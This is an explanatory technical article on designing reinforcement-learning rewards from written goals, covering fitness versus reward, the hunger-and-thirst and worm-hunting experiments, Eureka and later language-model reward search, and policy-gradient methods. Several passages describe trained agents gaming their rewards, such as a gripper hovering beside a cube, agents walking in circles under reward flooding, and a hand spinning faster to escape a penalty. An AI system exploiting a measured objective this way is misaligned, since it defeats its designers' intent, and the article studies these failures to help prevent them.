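# Reward design from written goals when the fitness function is hidden

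## Reward functions, policies and fitness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. Reward design means choosing that signal. Designers usually start from a goal they could write down in a sentence rather than from a number. They judge the trained agent by their own standard, the fitness function, which may differ from the reward. Reward design is hardest when the fitness function is hidden, meaning that nobody can consult it while writing and comparing rewards. The ideas needed to state this problem come from research in 2009 and 2010, in which fitness was as simple as a count of meals.

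### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

In one example, a robot gripper must lift a cube from a table. Many times a second, the agent receives the *state*, which consists of the joint angles, the gap between the fingers and the position of the cube. It outputs an *action*, here a set of motor commands. Physics then produces the next state, a step called the *transition*. Transitions can be random, since the same squeeze may or may not hold the cube. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training changes the policy but not the table, cube or motors.

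After every transition the agent also receives a reward, a single number that a *reward function* R computes from the state and sometimes the action. The simplest choice for the cube is 1 on every step in which the cube hangs at least ten centimetres above the table, and 0 on every other step. The agent maximises the sum of these numbers over time, the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

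The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. With γ = 0.9 it keeps about 0.003%, so a lift that takes a hundred steps to reach would add very little to the return from the first move. Because transitions are random, the same policy earns different returns on different attempts. The usual objective is therefore the expected return, which is the average over attempts.

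An untrained gripper almost never lifts the cube, so under the simple reward nearly every attempt returns zero and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward design, places this at one end of a trade-off, where yes-or-no completion flags in robotics match the designer's intent but can be too sparse to learn from. Towards the other end, a designer might give the gripper a small reward on each step for keeping its fingers near the cube. This is much easier to learn, but the gripper can collect the reward indefinitely by hovering beside the cube without lifting it. That is a small case of reward hacking, which means gaining on the measured objective while doing worse on the intended one.

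### Reward and fitness

The word "reward" often means both the signal that steers a learner and the standard used to judge the result. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) calls the signal reward and the standard fitness, a distinction modeled on evolution. Natural selection favors animals that reproduce successfully, but an animal learns from signals inside its own body, which respond to food and also to play and exploration.

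A fitness function F takes a whole history of an agent's interaction with its environment and returns one number, which need not be broken down into steps. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox notes that evolutionary algorithms use "fitness" for what reinforcement learning calls "return", and have no counterpart to the per-step reward. For the gripper, F might be the share of a hundred test attempts that end with the cube held ten centimetres up.

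The reward design problem is then to find

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

In the formula, R is one candidate reward function. A is the policy-optimisation method, meaning the learning algorithm with all its settings, and A(R) is the policy it produces when trained on R. F(A(R)) is the fitness of that policy. 𝓡 is the set of all candidates under consideration, and "arg max" selects those with the highest average fitness. The formula uses ∈ ("is one of") because several candidates may tie.

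The 𝔼, for expectation, is there because training involves luck. Two training runs on the same reward, from different random starting points, may leave one gripper with a firm grip and the other with a habit of knocking the cube off the table. A designer who scored each candidate on a single run would partly be choosing the luckiest. In a longer treatment, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write out two averages where the short formula has one:

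$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(R),\, M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here M is an environment drawn from a distribution P, which might vary the weight of a cube, and h is the history of the agent learning in M from the reward R. The history covers the agent's entire life, including its early mistakes, so this F measures the learning as well as the final policy. In the short formula, F measures only the trained policy, so early mistakes don't affect the score.

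Both formulas contain one search inside another. The inner loop trains a policy on one reward, and the outer loop proposes, compares and revises rewards. F appears only in the outer loop. Discounting belongs to the inner loop. Singh and colleagues stress that γ is a setting of the agent and does not affect the fitness of a given history.

If 𝓡 includes a reward that copies fitness, then by definition the best reward in 𝓡 does at least as well as that copy. Whether it does better depends on the agent and the world.

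### The hunger-and-thirst experiment

Singh and colleagues tested this in a toy six-by-six grid world in which walls with gaps separate four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another. These locations vary between environments but stay fixed for the 75,000 steps of an agent's life. The agent can move in four directions, eat and drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating ends hunger for one step. Drinking ends thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step. Fitness increases by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not directly add to it.

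The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for the discounted future reward of each action a in each state s. After each step the agent nudges one entry of the table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\big]$$

The bracket adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′, and the learning rate α controls how much each update changes the current estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it acts at random.

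A candidate reward could depend on two facts only, whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each candidate was a set of four numbers between −1 and 1. The team tried 3,240 of them. For each one they ran agents through whole lifetimes in sampled environments, computed the fitness of every life and took the average. They repeated this over a coarse grid of learning and exploration rates and kept the best setting, so that a good reward would not lose for want of tuning. The winner was this one:

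| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that copied fitness would have equal numbers within each row, because fitness ignores thirst. Many candidates beat every reward of that kind, and all of those candidates penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. Fitness peaked when the reward for being thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for not being thirsty, which is the gap in the top row. Only penalties in a narrow band around that value beat the rewards that copied fitness. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for far longer, but those agents ate too seldom. The bottom row gives a fed agent more reward for being thirsty, which is odd but probably matters little because agents spend so little time fed.

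The thirst penalty helps because the agent receives it as soon as it becomes thirsty. With a reward that copies fitness, the agent learns the value of a drink only after the value of a meal some steps later has propagated back through the table.

The most literal copy of the fitness function, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a lack of exploration. The agent's value estimates start near zero, so a small negative reward on each hungry step lowers the estimates of actions it has already tried, which leads it to try others. A reward that never goes below zero cannot have this effect.

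These results come from a world built to show the point, and "best" means the best of 3,240 candidate rewards. A second experiment shows the same thing more starkly. Food sat inside boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so fitness could not rise during the first 10,000 steps, whatever the agent did. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave a smaller penalty for being hungry with a half-open box (−0.01) than for other hungry states (−0.05). Agents trained on it had already learned to open boxes by the time food appeared.

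### Why a limited learner gains from a different reward

A perfect maximiser given F as its reward would reach the highest attainable fitness, so no other reward could improve on it. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attributed the gains from using a different reward to the agent's limits. It may plan only a few moves ahead, see only part of its world, or have a wrong model of it. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the gains disappear as these limits do. One of their experiments shows this pattern clearly.

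In that experiment a simulated bird hunts a worm in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. After each meal a new worm appears at the end of another corridor. The bird plans *d* moves ahead with a model it learns as it goes, and it must look eight moves ahead to find the farthest worm. When the worm lies beyond the planning depth, every plan scores zero under the designer's reward and the bird moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second term to the reward, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The term is large for actions the bird has not taken recently, so the bird sweeps the corridors systematically. They then tuned the weights of the two terms separately for each depth. At depth 0 the bird cannot plan, and the new reward made no difference. From depth 8 upwards the designer's reward was optimal. Between those depths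 the tuned reward helped a good deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two moves further ahead.

In a variant of the experiment, the bird could see the worm only when they shared a square. The bird's model wrongly treated what the bird saw as the full state, so it kept predicting worms where the bird had found them before. When the designer's true goal was used directly as the reward, the bird got stuck. The average that Sorg and colleagues report works out at fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, much worse than the roughly 1,200 eaten by a bird moving at random with no reward. With the tuned reward, the bird ate about 14,900, and an agent that kept proper track of where the worm could be ate about 23,000.

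Other work on reward design is more conservative. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, for example, Devidze (2024) looks for rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best under the original reward. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping rewards, which are added to the original reward for this purpose, cannot solve the bird's problem, because the bird has to keep exploring all its life and the influence of a shaping reward fades as learning proceeds.

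R* therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. Knox reports from experiments in the hunger-and-thirst world that the best reward for one combination of algorithm, settings and task can be suboptimal for another. An engineer who changes the gripper's learning algorithm may have to search for the best reward again.

### Reward search before language models

Trying every candidate is practical only when there are few numbers to set. With ten possible values per number, four numbers give ten thousand candidates and ten numbers give ten billion. Researchers had several ways to avoid searching them all before language models could write rewards.

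The simplest way to search for a reward function was to fix a template and tune its weights. The bird's reward, for example, has two terms and two weights. In another of their worlds, Sorg and colleagues used three terms: one for eating, one for being in places that the agent's model predicts badly, and one for actions it has rarely tried. The best weights were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047, so the agent avoided the places it could not model and took the longer route. Sorg and colleagues had expected the signs but had no precise intuition about the values. Weights rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 still did well, both in that world and in a second one with a different trap. Searching a template takes little computation, but a person has to think of the useful terms first.

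Genetic programming loosens that restriction by searching over small programs. It scores a population of them, keeps and varies the better ones, and repeats. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used a system called PushGP to evolve reward programs for the hunger-and-thirst world. With hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best reward found by exhaustive search, which was limited to values on a coarse grid. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the evolved reward slightly, and adding meaningless random inputs slowed the search only a little. Niekum presents these as early results in a domain he chose because it was small.

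A third method, from Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusts the reward while the agent is using it. A planning agent turns its reward into behaviour by a fixed computation, so the weights θ in the reward are indirectly parameters of the policy. The algorithm calculates how a small change in θ would alter the agent's choice of actions, combines this with the designer's own reward as it comes in, and moves θ in the direction that raises the designer's average reward. It typically settles on a local optimum, a reward that no small change improves. In the worm-hunting world, it improved the performance of short-sighted planners but gave no benefit at planning depth 6, which was enough to reach any worm in that version.

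Most practitioners use none of these. Knox and his collaborators surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, writing one, training on it, looking at the behaviour and then revising the function.

All of the automated searches could compute F, which a designer with only a written goal may be unable to do. F was a count of steps without hunger or of worms eaten. The exhaustive and genetic searches computed it for every candidate over many lifetimes, and gradient ascent used the designer's reward at every step.

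Such strange rewards were also safe to use because F could be computed. Knox generally advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes and leave out hints about how to achieve them, but he allows an exception for a shaped reward inside a larger algorithm controlled by an unshaped reward or a fitness function. In the hunger-and-thirst world, the search discards a reward whose thirst penalty is too large because it lowers the count of fed steps. A written goal such as "Lift the cube gently" doesn't provide a count like this for comparing rewards.

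## Turning a written goal into reward code

A large language model can write a reward function as a short program when given a goal such as "Lift the cube gently" and the simulator's code. Designers no longer have to choose a template or a list of terms first. They still need a way to tell which programs are good, and the best-known methods use a fitness function that a computer can evaluate.

### The reward generation problem

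*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) adapted the reward design problem to this setting and called the result the reward generation problem. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) uses nearly the same definition for a racing video game. The definition keeps the environment M, the space 𝓡 of candidate rewards, the policy-optimisation method A and the fitness function F, and adds a task description q, which is a string of ordinary text. The reward must now be written as code.

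The written goal q gives a language model something to work from, but the formula for the best reward is essentially unchanged and does not include q. The fitness function F still defines success, and q is only evidence about F. Two designers who both write "Lift the cube gently" may have different fitness functions, say because one worries about dents and the other about noise, and they may then need different rewards. Rewording q changes the reward code a language model is likely to write, but not which reward is best.

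The task list in *Eureka* shows how loosely q can describe F. For one robot arm, q is "To open the cabinet door", and F equals 1 when the variable for the door's position exceeds 0.39, a threshold nobody could infer from q. In another task, which involves two robot hands, a kettle and a bucket, q describes pouring water, but F only checks that the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket.

Somebody seems to have swapped the official descriptions of two door tasks. In the description of DoorOpenInward, the hands must close an open door, but F counts a success when the door-handle distance is above 0.5. In the description of DoorCloseInward, they must open a closed door, but F requires a distance below 0.5. A search that has only q would have no way to detect this mistake, while one that can compute F can recover from it by discarding rewards that produce the wrong door position.

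The definition also assumes that code can describe the states, actions and transitions. In practice, language models can write reward code from less information. Eureka's script extracts only the part of the source code that computes the agent's observations. For Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues supplied a list of state and action variables with names, types and comments, and relied on the language model's general knowledge of physics and racing for the rest. They acknowledge putting effort into the names and comments, so some of the designer's knowledge reached the model through these rather than through q. The variables also limit what a reward can express. If nothing in the gripper's code records contact force, no program can directly reward a gentle grip.

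### How Eureka searches

Eureka set the pattern for most later work. It keeps the two loops of the earlier searches but has a language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, propose and revise the rewards. One search goes like this:

1. Eureka sends GPT-4 the task description, the extracted environment code and a general instruction to write a reward function. It leaves out any existing reward code. The instruction includes formatting tips, such as returning every component of the reward separately as well as the total, but no hints about the particular task.
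2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some of them crash. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO, a standard policy-optimisation method, trains one policy on each working program.
4. Eureka computes F for every policy and picks the reward with the highest score.
5. Eureka summarises in text how training went under that reward. Ma and colleagues call this summary *reward reflection*. It lists the value of each reward component, and of F, at regular points during training.
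6. GPT-4 receives the winning program with its reflection and writes 16 new programs. The prompt contains only the winner of the latest round, not the earlier history.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the highest-scoring reward from any round. Each search produces up to 80 candidate rewards, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment, for a total of up to 400. Each candidate needs its own trained policy and its own value of F. A single search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

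F is a single number, so it can't show which part of a reward is at fault. Reward reflection makes up for this by also reporting the values of the reward's components during training. The prompt includes advice for GPT-4 on how to use them. If a component stays at the same value throughout training, the agent is not learning to improve it, and the advice is to rescale, rewrite or drop it. The advice is to shrink a component that is far larger than the others, and to start again if the success rate stays near zero. When Ma and colleagues cut the reflection down to the values of F alone, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

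### A reward and one revision

Eureka's rewards are usually weighted sums of a few terms. In one of the published examples, q is "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible" and F measures forward progress per step. In the second round of the search, GPT-4 wrote

$$R = e^{v} + e^{h}$$

where v is the forward velocity and h is the height of the torso. Both terms have a weight of 1. The reflection on this reward included these values:

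| | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity term | 1.05 | 204.21 | 235.50 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| F | −0.05 | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 136.41 | 142.11 |

The velocity term grew about two-hundredfold while the posture term barely moved. GPT-4 pointed this out in its reply and rewrote the reward as

$$R' = e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a \rVert/5}$$

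where ‖a‖ is the overall size of the motor commands, so the weights are now 1, 1 and −1. At a forward velocity of 5, the velocity term drops from about 148 to about 2.7, and it no longer swamps everything else. The new term makes large motor commands costly. F rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

GPT-4 can also revise the weights. One reward for a robot hand that turns an object began as an unweighted sum of a rotation term and a fingertip term. After several changes, it was 0.5 times the rotation term, plus 0.3 times the fingertip term, minus 0.2 times a penalty on spinning speed.

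That penalty appears in another example for the same hand, where GPT-4 described it as a penalty for large angular velocities. But for a speed ω above 5, the formula is exp(−10(ω − 5)), which is close to 1 just over the threshold and practically zero at ω = 6, so the hand can escape the penalty by spinning faster. F still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and the revised reward won its round. Some of that rise may be luck, since Eureka trains only one policy per candidate and then takes the best of the batch. Selection by F depends on what a program does in training, not on its comments. Someone with only q and the code would have to find the error by reading the code.

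### The comparison with human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from the Isaac Gym collection and 20 from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. The researchers who designed the tasks also wrote the rewards that came with the benchmarks.

The headline figure is that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks. That figure corresponds to 24 tasks on which Eureka matched or beat the human reward: all nine from Isaac Gym and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. A second headline figure, an average improvement of 52%, uses a normalised score,

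$$\frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{\lvert \text{human} - \text{sparse} \rvert}$$

in which "sparse" is the result of training directly on F. A method that does no better than this scores 0, and one that equals the human reward scores 1. On a few tasks Eureka's score was enormous (one cabinet reward reached 11.98), so Ma and colleagues limited each task to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging. The 52% therefore depends partly on where they put the limit.

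The comparison between Eureka and the human rewards was biased in both directions. Ma and colleagues kept the PPO settings that the benchmark authors had tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka had the advantage of picking its winner from hundreds of candidates using F, which also graded the final result, although that grade came from five fresh training runs. The 2023 experiment showed that a language model with plenty of computing power and access to F could usually find a reward at least as good as an expert's at raising F.

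People may prefer an agent that scores slightly lower on the task. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic reflection with a person's plain-language comments and had GPT-4 write one reward per round for the running humanoid. The resulting agent ran slightly slower than the best agent from the ordinary search. But when 20 students not involved in the research watched videos of both, a large majority preferred the slower one, which had a safer and more stable gait.

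### A person's comments or a fixed template

In Text2Reward, from the same period, a language model writes reward code from the task description and a compact representation of the environment (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *When LLM Reward Design Fails*). The model works on one reward at a time, revising the code based on comments from a person who has watched the trained agent. The person never has to express F as a number.

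These methods take up a person's time, and *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that their dependence on manual intervention keeps them from scaling well. If a search tried 80 candidates, as Eureka's does, someone would have to watch and compare 80 agents. Text2Reward avoids this by trying far fewer rewards, which also gives it fewer chances of finding a good one.

Language to Rewards, another system from 2023, restricts what the language model may write. In one call, the model fills in a fixed template that describes the motion. In a second call, it turns this description into calls to reward terms that engineers wrote in advance, setting only their parameters, such as targets and weights. In the original system, a motion planner uses the reward directly to choose actions, so the system does not train a policy or search over rewards.

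Ma and colleagues rebuilt Language to Rewards to compare it with Eureka, using PPO in place of the planner. For the humanoid that should run as fast as possible, the language model chose a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading straight at the target. The rebuilt system's speed term penalises any difference from the chosen speed, so an agent that ran faster than 3.6 would lose reward. The normalised score was 0.0. The rebuilt system was comparable to the human rewards on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but fell well behind on complex ones. Ma and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how much effort people put into the template and the terms, and their test is weak evidence about the original system with its planner. The template also has an advantage, because engineers can check a handful of fixed terms once, whereas every free-form program may contain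 a new mistake like the spinning penalty.

### Methods that still need the fitness function

Without F, Eureka could still write 16 programs and train 16 policies, but it could not choose among them or pick an overall winner at the end. The reflection would also lose its success figures. Later methods have improved the search considerably, but they still depend on F.

MLREF, for example, treats the terms of a reward as reusable modules. It builds each reward as

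$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, m_k(s,a)$$

where every m_k is a small program with a name and a stated purpose, and w_k is its weight. A language model adds, deletes, modifies and rewrites modules in a shared pool. In each round MLREF trains policies on three variants of the pool and discards any variant that scores too far below the best result so far. If two surviving variants contain different versions of a module, it keeps the version from the better performer. If none survives, it goes back to the previous pool. The weights come partly from the language model's opinion and partly from how closely each module's values followed the performance curve during training. Liu and colleagues therefore need F throughout each training run, and not just at the end.

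Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, go further and train the model that writes the rewards. Their method, DERL, works on text-based household and science tasks and on mathematics problems. A small language model combines a few ready-made checks into an arithmetic expression. One such expression is g₁ + g₂·g₃/2 − g₄/3, where g₁ records whether the agent completed the task and the others score its steps in the early, middle and late parts of the attempt. Each expression trains its own policy, and the success rate v of that policy on a set of validation tasks becomes the reward for the model that wrote the expression:

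$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{v_i - \bar{v}}{\sigma_v}$$

Here v̄ and σ_v are the mean and standard deviation of v over all expressions in the same round. Training makes expressions with above-average scores more likely in the next round. Eureka uses F to pick the best candidates, but DERL also uses it as the only training signal for the reward-writing model. F is easy to compute in these domains because either the environment reports completion or a program can compare an answer with the correct one.

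F has its largest role in ARBO, an "agentic black-box" search described in *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026). Eureka follows a fixed script and keeps little record of what it has tried. ARBO gives a language-model agent a file system with the full record of every candidate, including scores, curves for each reward term and error messages, and the agent chooses what to read before it writes the next batch. A separate program, which the agent cannot run or edit, trains and scores the policies. The agent receives the definition of F at the start, as part of the task specification. Scores also determine when the agent must abandon its best approach so far and try something new.

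The fitness function F guides the search but makes a poor reward itself. When Li and colleagues trained policies directly on the success signal for ten two-handed tasks, the average success rate was 1.4%, compared with 91.8% using the rewards that ARBO found. Finding those rewards took up to 128 evaluations of F per task, and each evaluation can take hours of training. They also note that because the search uses only scores and text, a policy may score well by moving unnaturally without the record showing it.

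### How generated rewards fail

Most of this work measures a search's final performance. Wang and colleagues instead studied what goes wrong in individual rewards. Their main tests were nine small grid worlds in which the agent receives a reward only for finishing the whole task, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write additional rewards for the intermediate steps and trained the agents with PPO.

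Two failures were common. The more damaging one was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. The other was misreading the interface, for instance by using the wrong number for an action or relying on an undocumented variable. Rewards too weak to have an effect were rarer.

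Wang and colleagues then tried to repair such programs. After a short trial run, their system compared the mean reward with the success rate, added a warning to the prompt if the pattern looked suspicious, and asked for a revision, up to three times. These are average success rates for four of the nine grid worlds, over ten runs each:

| Task | No added reward | One attempt | With revisions | Written by hand |
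|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best with no added reward. The gains on the other two tasks are large, but the specific warnings may have contributed little to them, since the prompt for revisions also contained a general list of common failures. On KeyCorridor, revising from the numbers alone gave 11.5% success, adding the list raised it to 70.7%, and adding the warnings raised it to 86.7%. Ten runs were too few to tell whether the warnings caused a real improvement.

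In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt the same list and a complete description of the interface, which eliminated the misread interfaces. Across three language models and two tasks, the effect of revising ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three on KeyCorridor, reached 84.2% there on its first attempt. Much of the apparent success of debugging with the weaker prompt probably came from giving the model information it should have had from the start.

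Choosing among several attempts also helped. On DoorKey-8×8, writing three reward programs, testing each briefly and keeping the best led to 92.3% success without any revision. In another experiment on that task, they trained agents on every combination of five reward programs and five random seeds. Differences between the programs accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. Because success depended mostly on which program the model happened to write, being able to tell good programs from bad ones helped a great deal.

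Wang and colleagues relied on the task's success rate, including for their warnings about reward hacking. The system warned of reward hacking when the mean reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 0.2. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had only a continuous measure of performance and no criterion for success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero for every agent. Mean rewards were around 2,000, so the warning appeared after every trial run, and the language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

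## What policy-optimisation methods assume about the reward

The policy-optimisation method A takes a reward function and returns a policy. How it does this determines what properties the reward must have and explains why a designer usually can't give it the fitness function F instead.

### Where the reward enters

Most of these methods train a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, θ. In state s, the network assigns action a the probability π_θ(a|s). Training adjusts θ to raise the expected return J(θ), which requires the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. This gradient is hard to compute because θ affects the return only through the physics, and nobody has a usable formula for how a cube slips between two fingers.

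The way round this starts from the probability of one whole episode τ, meaning one attempt from start to finish:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\;\pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(a_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1})\,P(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$$

Here P stands for the physics and T for the number of steps. The derivation in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) then goes as follows:

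1. The expected return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of p_θ(τ) times the return G(τ). Only p_θ(τ) depends on θ, so the gradient is the sum of ∇p_θ(τ) times G(τ).
2. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇p_θ(τ) equals p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ). This turns the sum back into an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by acting.
3. The logarithm turns the long product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the physics don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero and they drop out.

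What remains is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each term ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t), called a score, is the direction in θ that makes the action taken more likely. The reward enters only through the return, which multiplies the score. Averaging the bracket over a batch of recorded episodes gives the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams published in 1992.

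Suppose the gripper makes a single choice, whether to squeeze, and one parameter sets the probability of squeezing through a logistic curve. If that probability is 0.2, the score is 0.8 for squeezing and −0.2 for not squeezing. If squeezing earns 1 and not squeezing earns 0, the average of return times score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × 0 = 0.16, which equals the slope of the expected return. If both choices earned 1, the two terms would cancel, because changing the probability would not change the expected return.

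The cancellation holds in general because scores average to zero. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses this to remove every reward received before an action from that action's multiplier. A squeeze at step 50 can't have affected the rewards at steps 1 to 49, which only add noise. But if the only reward comes at the end of the episode, there are no earlier rewards to remove, and a well-judged squeeze and a pointless wobble in the same successful attempt get the same credit, apart from discounting. The estimate is still correct on average, but any one batch can be far off, and the learner may need a great many episodes to distinguish the squeeze from the wobble.

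### What PPO and soft actor-critic add

PPO, the method used in Eureka, works in rounds. In each round, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), it runs the current policy to collect data, estimates an *advantage* Â for every action, and then updates both the policy and a second function that predicts returns. The advantage measures how much higher the return was after an action than the return predicted for that state. Subtracting the prediction makes the estimate less noisy.

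PPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The ratio ρ_t is the action's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with positive Â by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. The reward still enters only as a multiplier, now as part of Â.

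Soft actor-critic, or SAC, keeps old data and reuses it, whereas PPO collects fresh data in every round. It trains one network to act and another, the critic, to estimate the value of actions. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) lists a third ingredient, a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

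The entropy 𝓗 is high when the policy spreads its choices widely, and the temperature α sets the weight of this entropy bonus. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary expected return. The bonus encourages exploration, but it also makes the scale of the reward matter. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy earns the highest ordinary return, but with α fixed it makes the bonus a tenth as large relative to the reward. Two rewards that rank all behaviour identically can therefore train different policies.

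### What the reward has to provide

These methods need five things from a reward:

- It must be a number, given at every step or at least once per episode, because it has to multiply a gradient. A comment such as "too rough" can't do that until something converts it into a number.
- The training code must be able to compute it from variables it holds, such as positions, speeds and contact forces.
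- It must be cheap enough to compute millions of times.
- It must stay the same during a run. PPO's predictions come from rewards it has already seen, and SAC's stored data includes the rewards the agent received at the time. If the reward changes halfway, both are out of date.
- Its sum over time must be highest for the behaviour the designer wants. Reward flooding breaks this requirement.

Software can check some of these assumptions before training. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, each generated program has to run for one step in the environment and return finite numbers of the right shape within 60 seconds. No such check exists for the last assumption, which depends on what the designer wants.

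Researchers sometimes work around the need for a stable reward. LaRes, a published method that the benchmark study reimplements, trains several agents on different rewards from one shared store of experience. It recomputes the stored rewards for each agent, which is practical because the rewards are short programs. If the rewards were a person's scores, that person would have to score all the old data again.

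The methods don't need a differentiable reward. The gradient formula differentiates only the policy, not the return, so a reward program can contain if-statements, thresholds and yes-or-no flags. The methods also don't need a model of the environment. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) calls it somewhat surprising that a single simulation is enough to estimate the full gradient, even for a system whose dynamics are unknown. Because of this freedom, a language model can write almost any reward program, but the policy won't necessarily learn from it. If every attempt earns zero, every term in the REINFORCE estimate is also zero.

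### Why F cannot take the place of R

In most of the benchmark study's comparisons, a search tries eight rewards in each of five rounds and trains a policy on each for a million steps. That makes 40 million reward evaluations but only 40 policies to assess. If each assessment took one second, assessing the policies would take 40 seconds, while assessing every step in sequence would take about 463 days.

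Other searches have an even wider gap. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to judge the trained policies. On tabletop robot tasks, they train one policy on each of four rewards per round for five rounds. Each policy trains for 50 million steps, so reward functions run a billion times in total for 20 policies. They point out that reward code is light enough to run in about 2,000 copies of the simulator at once, while large learned reward models take a lot of compute to evaluate in such simulators.

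F also cannot score a single movement of the gripper, because it scores a trained policy or a whole history. A designer could instead compute a score at the end of each episode and use that as the reward. With episodes of 500 steps, 40 million steps make 80,000 episodes, which would still require 2,000 times as many assessments as there are policies. The learner would then get only one reward for every 500 actions.

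Lee and colleagues' results show how much a sparse reward can hinder learning, even when computing the score takes no effort. They trained policies with SAC on 12 tabletop tasks, using either a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise or the detailed step-by-step rewards that the benchmark's developers had written. The average success rate was 0.17 with the sparse reward and 0.74 with the detailed ones, even though the sparse reward was the same check that decided whether an attempt counted as a success. In one task, a robot arm has to plug in a charger, and the check requires the charger to be within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target. An arm that moves at random will hardly ever meet this requirement.

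### Goals that no step reward can express

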